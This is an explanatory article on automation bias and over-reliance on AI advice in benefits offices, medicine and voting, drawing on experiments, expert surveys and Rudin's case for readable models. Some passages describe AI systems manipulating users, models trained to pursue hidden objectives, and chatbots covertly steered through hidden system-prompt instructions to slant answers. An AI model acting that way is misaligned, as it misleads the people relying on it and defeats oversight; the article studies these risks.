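# Over-reliance on AI judgement and the use of AI for political manipulation

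## The two warnings and the argument that connects them

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems to judge whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay a loan, and which party's tax plan would leave a family better off. Critics give two warnings about this. The first is that a wrong judgement may guide a great many people before anyone notices the error. The second is that whoever can adjust the system gains influence over everyone who trusts it, and can use that influence for political ends.

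An official in a benefits office might ask the agency's AI system whether someone claiming housing support is a fraud risk, and get the answer yes. Nothing on the screen shows which facts produced that answer, and nobody in the office could work it out from the software. With forty more files waiting, the official signs, and the claimant's payments stop.

Perhaps the claimant is honest and the system has mixed up two people with the same name. Or perhaps someone with access to the system has set it to flag claimants from districts that vote for the opposition. The official can't tell which has happened, because the screen shows the same "yes" in both cases.

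### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Some fraud-scoring tools are statistical models built only for that job and fitted to past cases. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is more general. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The model calculates how probable each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) is, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. What the model learned in training is stored in billions of numbers, called parameters, and not as a list of facts or rules that someone could read.

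Training starts with text from websites, books and other sources. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and slants this way. If the training data mention a neighbourhood mainly in stories about benefit fraud, that association can bias an answer about a claimant who lives there.

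After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on the judgements of people who compare answers and choose the better one. This later training largely determines which requests the chatbot refuses, how confident it sounds and how it handles contested political questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on the most capable systems, notes that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating its users. This can happen because the training rewards answers that people like, which are not always the most truthful ones.

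The company that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. A single line there, such as an instruction to treat missing paperwork as a sign of fraud, can change the answers in every office that uses the tool. Someone can write that line in minutes, without retraining the model. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or an organisation's own files and gives the model what it finds along with the user's question. The answer is then about as good as those documents, and an outdated record can do as much damage as a planted one.

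Different people control these influences. The developer picks the training data and directs the later training. The agency, or the firm that sells it the tool, writes the system prompt. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit a database may be able to influence the documents the chatbot retrieves, and some of what people publish ends up in the next model's training data.

### Advice and decision, persuasion and manipulation

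In the benefits office, the system gave advice and a person decided. If the software had stopped the payments itself, that would have been an automated decision. The word "delegation" covers both letting an AI system decide and letting it supply the judgement on which a person bases a decision. In practice, there can be very little difference between the two. If an official signs forty files an hour without opening them, the outcomes are the same as if the software had decided alone.

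Delegation is not always a mistake, since the advice may be right, and better than the official's own judgement. Over-reliance is the narrower case of following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. If a phone call to the claimant would have cleared up the confusion over names, the official over-relied. If no check was possible and the official's own guess would have been no better, the claimant suffers just the same, but preventing that would have taken a better system rather than a more careful official.

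In the political warning, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, fairly or unfairly. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They concede that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and harmful manipulation begins.

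When a voter asks a chatbot about a pension reform, and the answer convinces them by making the case for the reform with accurate figures, that is rational persuasion. But if the company behind the chatbot has instructed it to leave out the strongest objection whenever the subject comes up, the company is manipulating the voter, even if every sentence in the answer is true, because it is moving them towards a goal they know nothing about.

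Disclosure does not fully settle the matter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, points out that openness about a system's aims can mislead when it is partial and selective. Its example is a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health but also serves to keep the user engaged. A person may also be only partly aware of an influence, knowing that it is at work but not what it does to them.

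Steering means deliberately tilting a system's outputs towards a political end, and it is not always manipulation. If a party steers a campaign chatbot but puts its own name on it, voters who know whose chatbot it is can discount its answers.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind both warnings runs as follows.

1. People defer to the system: they act on its output, often without checking it.
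2. They cannot inspect it, so they cannot find out why it produced that output.
3. It is sometimes wrong.
4. Many people and institutions rely on the same system, or on products that share the same underlying model.
5. Some actors can tilt what it puts out, openly or in secret.

Deference, opacity and error (premises 1 to 3) are enough to cause a single injustice. The system flags an honest claimant, the official goes along with it (psychologists call the pull towards the machine's answer automation bias), and neither official nor claimant can identify the step that went wrong. Shared reliance makes the problem much larger. Suppose a claimant can take a refusal to two further officials, and each official, judging alone, wrongly refuses an honest claimant one time in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse the same honest claimant once in 8,000 cases (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20).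 If all three instead follow the same system, which is also wrong one time in twenty, they all refuse the honest claimant in one case out of twenty. The system is as accurate as each official was, but the officials no longer correct one another's mistakes, and their three matching refusals look like confirmation.

Some decisions are so grave that an error can do serious harm without being repeated. An officer who has minutes to judge whether a radar track is an incoming missile may rely on an AI system only once, but a single mistake could be catastrophic.

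Political manipulation also needs deference, opacity and shared reliance (premises 1, 2 and 4), but it requires control (premise 5) instead of error. The system may win trust by answering well about medicines, tax forms and train times, while someone slants its answers on the few questions that matter to them. Gabriel and colleagues list perceived trustworthiness and perceived knowledge among the ways an assistant could come to influence its users. If they are right, accuracy on everything else makes the slanted answers more effective.

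More accurate AI would help with only one of the two problems. It weakens the warning about error, at least if people do not relax their checks faster than the system improves, but it does not stop whoever controls a system from tilting its answers for political ends. Opacity also works differently in the two cases. An honest developer would gladly correct a mistake but may be unable to find it, whereas a controller who has tilted a system already knows about the tilt and has good reason to hide it from users.

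The number of users matters for influence as much as for error. One voter who gets slanted advice will not change an election. But Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and a company can change its chatbot's instructions for all users at once.

Gabriel and colleagues link delegation to power, writing that when people delegate decisions to an assistant, "they also delegate their decision-making to the wishes of the agent's actual controller". The official in the benefits office thinks of the system as the agency's tool. Its actual controller may be the agency, but it could also be the vendor, the developer of the underlying model or an intruder whom none of them has noticed. A malicious controller could get its way by slightly nudging how users decide, without having to issue orders.

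The passage comes at the end of a list of malicious uses, after more familiar ones such as stealing training data and hiding commands in documents. Gabriel and colleagues set the use it describes apart from those because it need not look like an attack. It might break no law or terms of service, and it might be hard even to recognise. They add that one or a few assistants may become able to guide the behaviour of many others, which would let a malicious actor reach large numbers of people through them. They present all this as a reason for further research, and the passage gives no measurements or real cases.

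Specialists disagree about how much covert control is feasible. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering, which means interfering with a model's development so that the model later behaves in ways its users do not expect. Researchers have shown they can train a model to pursue a simple hidden objective. It is an open question whether anyone could do this in practice to a widely used system, and some researchers believe security measures will be enough to prevent it.

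### How experts rate the two risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, looking five years ahead. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

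This scheme has no separate category for either warning, so the figures bear on them only indirectly. The closest category to error is false or misleading information, which covers systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. If companies and governments continue as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from it by 2030 at 12.8% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. For political manipulation, the closest category is disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, which 22.1% of the experts named among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralization of power (23.5%) were named more often. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from the centralization of power was 18.0%, or 11% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

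These percentages are the estimates of a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom nominated themselves, and they are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a good track record do. The ranking of the risks is likely more reliable than the absolute numbers, though having different experts rate different risks weakens the ranking too.

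Over-reliance has its own broad category, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe use in critical situations such as medical emergencies. The category's definition also mentions that malicious actors can exploit users' trust, which connects the two warnings. Over-reliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Experts rated severity only within their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list, and risks outside their fields may have seemed more salient. They may also have had harms in mind that the severity scale does not fully capture. The scale does seem to be part of the explanation for over-reliance, because a slow loss of judgement in offices and clinics is hard to express in deaths or dollars. When that loss does contribute to a disaster, an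 expert may well count the disaster under another category.

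## How people come to follow wrong advice from a machine

Psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines decades before people could ask a chatbot for advice. Much of the early work concerned pilots. As flight decks became more automated, pilots flew less and monitored more, but they still had to step in when the equipment met something it couldn't handle. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, note that people who supervise automated systems tend to lose track of the situation and then fail to correct the machine's errors.

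Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An error of commission happens when someone acts on a wrong output, as when a benefits official signs off on a mistaken recommendation and an honest claimant's payments stop. An error of omission happens when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the same official approves a forged application that the software didn't flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who attribute both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

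Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine classes a case as normal. Errors of commission are easier to study, since a researcher can deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

### Why people stop checking

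Checking a machine's output takes attention, which is limited. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Earlier reviews that they summarise found that mental overload is the main reason users don't verify an output, and that undue trust grows as verification gets harder. Even an official with only one file to handle may over-rely on a machine's output if checking it means going through three years of bank statements.

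When a system is usually right, checking its outputs looks pointless. If it errs once in fifty files, an official who checks all fifty finds nothing wrong in forty-nine of them and gradually stops checking. A more accurate system can therefore leave its users worse at catching the errors that remain. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift.

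*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

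Chatbots also present their advice fluently. An unsure human adviser tends to pause, stumble or rephrase, and listeners use these signs to judge how much to believe. Pearson and colleagues point out that AI output often lacks these signs. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". Fluency may plausibly make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

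Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes on the aviation research, concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews of two or more showed automation bias as often as people working alone. Participants in that study did better than the control group if the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

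In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. AI support improved their performance overall, but wrong suggestions overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. Earlier studies in other medical fields found reversal rates between 6% and 11%. Clinicians deferred more in an older study in *Black Box Warning*, accepting a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

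Rates like these are hard to compare because they may depend on how often the system errs as well as how readily people follow it. A system that is almost never wrong will rarely mislead anyone, even if its users are gullible. To measure gullibility, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this with ChatGPT in their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's answer to one question. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes a little thought. *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, gives an example. If five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would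 a hundred AIs need to write a hundred programs? The answer is five minutes, because each AI takes five minutes to write one program, but it is tempting to say a hundred.

In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 had the chatbot on their screen, to consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate, about 25 points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was faulty, about 14 points less (15 in the paper's abstract). The averages for the chatbot group include the trials in which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

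Press accounts give different figures for how often people accepted the wrong answers. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* gives 79.8%, while ČT24 gives "more than seventy per cent". Both fit the paper. In the first experiment, participants followed 79.8% of the wrong answers on trials where they had consulted the chatbot. Across all three experiments, they followed the wrong answer on 73.2% of such trials, rejected it and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%.

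Neither percentage measures how many people the chatbot misled. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to give, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy compared with people working alone better measures the harm.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. This matters because doubt normally prompts people to look something up or ask a colleague.

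A second preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), measured that doubt directly. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers had picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which interviewed one of the researchers, Valerio Capraro, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment, while people who could ask the AI declined only 6%. Across the experiments, those working alone got 27.5% right and those with AI 9.2%. People were less willing to decline even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures don't measure a chatbot's everyday accuracy, but they do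 show that people with AI advice answered questions when they would have done better to say "I don't know".

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. When this group consulted a faulty chatbot, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted more of its correct answers.

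That is a real improvement, but most of the problem remained. Rewards and feedback helped people on every kind of puzzle, including the one each participant did without AI. The rewarded group scored 64.2% on that puzzle and 45.5% when a faulty chatbot was available, a drop of about 19 points. The unrewarded group dropped about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. The comparison is rough because each person did only one unaided puzzle, but it shows no sign that the rewards reduced the harm from bad advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The official in the benefits office gets neither money nor feedback for being right, and may never learn that the claimant was honest.

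In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy with and without AI, but they found no reliable evidence that it changed how well people told good advice from bad. People who scored higher on trust in AI were more likely to follow the AI's faulty answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

The experiment's design is also relevant to the warning about political manipulation. Shaw and Nave controlled the chatbot with hidden instructions, much as a company does through the system prompt. They decided which questions it would answer wrongly and which wrong answer it would give. Nothing in the conversation revealed this, and most people who asked the chatbot accepted its wrong answer. A careful person can work out the solution to a puzzle alone, which is not true of most political questions.

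### When the advice is only a label

Pearson and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-made, and asked which were real. Each face had a one-line verdict beside it, and the researchers told some participants that the verdicts came from an AI and the others that they came from people. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

Participants classified about 76% of the faces correctly when the verdict they were given was right and about 57% when it was wrong. In an earlier study that used the same faces, people without guidance averaged 67%. A verdict therefore moved accuracy by about ten points in either direction, and overall the verdicts neither helped nor hurt. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the verdict came from an AI or from people.

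Participants were right 76% of the time when the guidance was correct and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues take this gap as a sign that people relied on the guidance when it was useful and disregarded it otherwise, but their data make this doubtful. Anyone who can often recognise a real face will agree with correct guidance more often than with wrong guidance, even without using it. Participants who said they had not used the guidance agreed with 29.6 of the 40 correct verdicts and 14.0 of the 40 wrong ones, close to the averages of 30.3 and 17.3 for all participants. Those who said they had always used it were the least accurate group, at 62%.

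People with more favourable attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-made ones, but when the researchers analysed the two guidance groups separately, this link appeared only among those who thought the guidance came from an AI. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding about trust, though both results are correlations, and people who trust AI more may also differ in other ways.

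The studies differ in too many ways to show why the chatbot influenced people so much more than the verdicts did. The chatbot had three advantages that a verdict beside a photograph lacked: people chose to ask it, it gave reasons, and its wrong answers were ones they already found tempting.

### Counting the gains and the losses

A single accuracy figure combines how often people take good advice with how often they resist bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which a person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both, while someone who always follows the AI's advice would score 100% on RAIR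 and zero on RSR.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two measures to 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original choice.

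The published counts allow all 736 decisions to be sorted by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 switched to the right answer, 61 stayed wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept the right answer, 17 lost it |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 kept the right answer, 6 lost it |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | None ended up right |

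RAIR comes from the first row and is 110/171, or 64.3%. RSR comes from the second and is 31/48, or 64.6%. The gain in accuracy that one should expect from the AI is then:

Expected gain = P(person wrong, AI right) × RAIR − P(person right, AI wrong) × (1 − RSR)

With the physicians' figures, the expected gain is (171/736 × 110/171) − (48/736 × 17/48), which is 14.9 − 2.3, or about 12.6 percentage points.

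Chanda and colleagues observed a gain of 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%. This differs from the formula's result because of the third row. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them in cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician. The formula leaves these six out because the AI's answer cannot have persuaded physicians to abandon an answer it matched. Something in the retrieved passages may have raised a doubt, or the physicians may just have had second thoughts.

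Reconsidering the questions may itself have improved some answers and worsened others. Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, and no comparison group reconsidered the questions without it, so part of the 11.8 points may have nothing to do with AI.

### When a wrong answer comes with a source

The average RSR, the share of right answers that physicians kept when CORA was wrong, was 64.6%, but it differed greatly depending on whether they thought CORA's passages supported its answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did. This second group accounted for 15 of the 17 right answers that physicians gave up.

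A passage that an AI cites can appear to support its answer, because it concerns the right disease and the right drug, yet not contain the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

The evidence is thin, with only 48 decisions to split into groups. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already half believed it may have been more willing to find support for it. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, and showing that citations cause the deference would require an experiment that did.

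If the pattern holds, deliberate wrong answers would probably mislead physicians more often than accidental ones. CORA's errors were accidental, and in about half of the 48 cases its passages failed to convince, which put the physicians on their guard. Someone who chooses the wrong answers can also choose the passages, and would naturally pick ones that look supportive. Physicians would then probably keep their right answers at a rate closer to 34.8% than 64.6%. At 34.8%, they would lose about 31 right answers on the 48 decisions in the table, instead of 17.

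The hospital might not notice, because with those extra losses and everything else unchanged, the expected gain only falls from 12.6 points to 10.7. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would still call the system a success. The drop would be even smaller if someone who wanted to promote one company's ointment tampered only with the few questions where it was an option.

### When deferring is the better bet

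Trusting machines less would not always lead people to better decisions. Shaw and Nave write that accepting AI answers without scrutiny is "not inherently irrational", since a statistically better system may deserve deference. The physicians' results support this. By the counts in the table, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians with CORA's help were right in 82.6%. They would have done about five percentage points better if they had copied its answer every time.

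Physicians who always took CORA's answer would have gained all 171 right answers in the first row and lost all 48 in the second. When only one of the two was right, it was CORA 78% of the time. A physician who knew that, and had no other way to judge the question, should have switched. Some of the 17 physicians' decisions that count as over-reliance may therefore have been sensible, even though they led to wrong answers.

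The opposite error, under-reliance, led to more wrong answers. In 61 cases the physicians kept a wrong answer when CORA offered the right one, over three times the number in which they gave up a right answer because of CORA's advice. When no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, they resisted nearly all of its bad advice, but they also rejected 33 of 50 correct suggestions. They would have got more answers right in these cases by always following CORA.

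Other studies find the same reluctance. Research cited by Rosbach and colleagues shows that people who receive advice on an estimate move on average only about 30% of the way towards it, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well-meant and independent. General practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI, however, moved 54% of the way. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that people who see themselves as experts may resist AI predictions because they overrate their own ability. Pearson and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment in which people using a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone, overturning its correct answers and accepting its mistakes.

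People can trust a machine too much and too little within the same hour. Urging them to be more trusting or more sceptical in general would reduce one error but increase the other, because they lack a way to tell good advice from bad.

The argument for deferring also depends on which questions the system's record covers. CORA's 87.5% comes from examination-style questions whose answers nobody had a stake in. A physician can reasonably expect similar accuracy on a similar question tomorrow, but the figure is no guide to a question that someone has tampered with. A person who follows the sensible rule of always deferring has an RSR of zero and so accepts every planted answer. If all 46 physicians copy CORA, they also all make the same mistakes, like the three benefits officials who followed one system.

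## Why errors in opaque systems are hard to see, and whether explanations help

Seeing how a system reached its answer would give people a way to tell good advice from bad. Without that, they notice an error only when something outside the system contradicts it. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose machine-learning model described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while ash was settling on people's cars. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) recounts the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and doubts that outsiders will ever learn what went wrong with the model. People could at least see from the ash that the rating was wrong, whereas an official looking at a fraud flag usually has no such outside evidence.

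### Secrecy, missing knowledge and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and systems too complex for even their builders to understand. Suppose the honest claimant whose housing support stopped asks the agency why its software flagged her.

The agency may refuse to disclose the scoring formula because the vendor treats it as a trade secret or because officials fear that fraudsters would learn to get round it. The formula may be simple. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, yet Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it. A law, a court or a purchasing contract can require disclosure. Rudin doubts that disclosure would help people cheat, since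 they should only be able to improve a well-designed credit score by becoming more creditworthy. Her argument is weaker for fraud detection, because a forger who learns that the software looks for mismatched addresses will make the addresses match and continue forging.

Now suppose the agency publishes the program. The claimant receives several thousand lines of code but still can't find the reason, because she can't read code. A programmer at a legal-aid office might find it in an afternoon: the software matches people by surname and year of birth. She needed expert help, and one expert's reading would help every other claimant too.

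If a large language model produced the flag, the programmer may not be able to work out why either. The model's engineers can inspect every parameter and repeat every multiplication without finding a reason that a person could judge. Publishing the model and having the expertise to read it are therefore not enough. The agency would need a simpler model or a reliable way to interpret the complex one.

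These sources of opacity often occur together, which makes deliberate bias easier to hide. A vendor can truthfully say that nobody fully understands its language model while not disclosing an instruction in the system prompt to be stricter with claimants from opposition districts. Anyone could understand that instruction if the vendor published the prompt. If the vendor had instead trained the same bias into the model, publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

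### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read in the first place. One of her examples predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

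An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises this sum:

Share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

A defence lawyer can see in seconds that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know that. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of the 130 entries on a form has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). If a record confused two people with the same name, readable rules would not correct it, but an official who saw that the flag came from a past conviction would know which record to check.

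The usual alternative is to keep the complex model, which Rudin calls a black box, and explain its decisions afterwards, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, the agency could discard the original and use the imitation instead, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, one claimant in ten gets a false explanation, and nobody can tell which claimants those are.

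An imitation of an opaque model can make the same predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could predict nearly the same arrests from race, which would wrongly suggest that the original model flagged someone for being black. It seems just as possible that an explanation would omit race when the original model does use it. A legal right to an explanation is worth little if explanations like these satisfy it.

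Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age and missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped her team more, because they exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct.

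The reply to Rudin is that images and text don't come in meaningful columns. A single pixel gives almost no evidence of whether a scan shows a tumour, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, brings major gains in computer vision. She answers that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. These models are still much less interpretable than a set of three rules, and no similarly short set of rules can process a claimant's letter and answer open-ended questions about it.

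Her proposed mandate takes account of this by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is. Under either version, the vendor of a fraud score fitted to tables of past cases would have to justify its opacity, while a general chatbot would probably meet the requirement. An agency that replaces such a score with a chatbot may therefore miss the chance to use a readable system. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer opaque products, since it is hard to charge per use for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

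### Clinicians and heatmaps

Hospitals that read scans with complex models can't simply switch to a rule list, so it matters whether explanations help the people who use those models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help from a model, they were right 73.0% of the time.

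A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a visual explanation. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. That difference, which the paper gives as 2.3 points, could be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have helped, but even a benefit at the top of that range would have left about four points of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

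The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the researchers' university, that the heatmaps did point to irrelevant features, such as low bone density. But a heatmap shows only location, so to use that clue a clinician had to work out that the model was inferring the patient's age from the bones and basing its diagnosis on age. Rudin had already shown an example in which a network's heatmaps for two possible labels of one photograph, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", looked essentially the same.

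The biased models in this experiment resemble a steered system. Someone had deliberately given them a slant that affected a particular group of people, and explanations that pointed to the irrelevant feature did not reliably expose it.

Heatmaps may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

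### When checking is easier than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such disappointing results, which is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, as when people had to read a written rationale to verify an answer about a short text. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

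They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no notable difference to over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a line is far quicker than searching the maze. Explanations helped less when they were harder to check, for example when a written list of moves replaced the drawing. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when right answers paid more.

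An official in the benefits office can check a flagged case within a minute if the explanation includes the fraud conviction behind the flag and the convicted person's date of birth. If the explanation is "irregular pattern of income", the official still has to go through three years of bank statements.

The maze result depends on explanations that Vasconcelos and colleagues designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Real systems don't guarantee this, and anyone who biased a system on purpose would try to make its explanations look sound.

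### Recent experiments with written explanations

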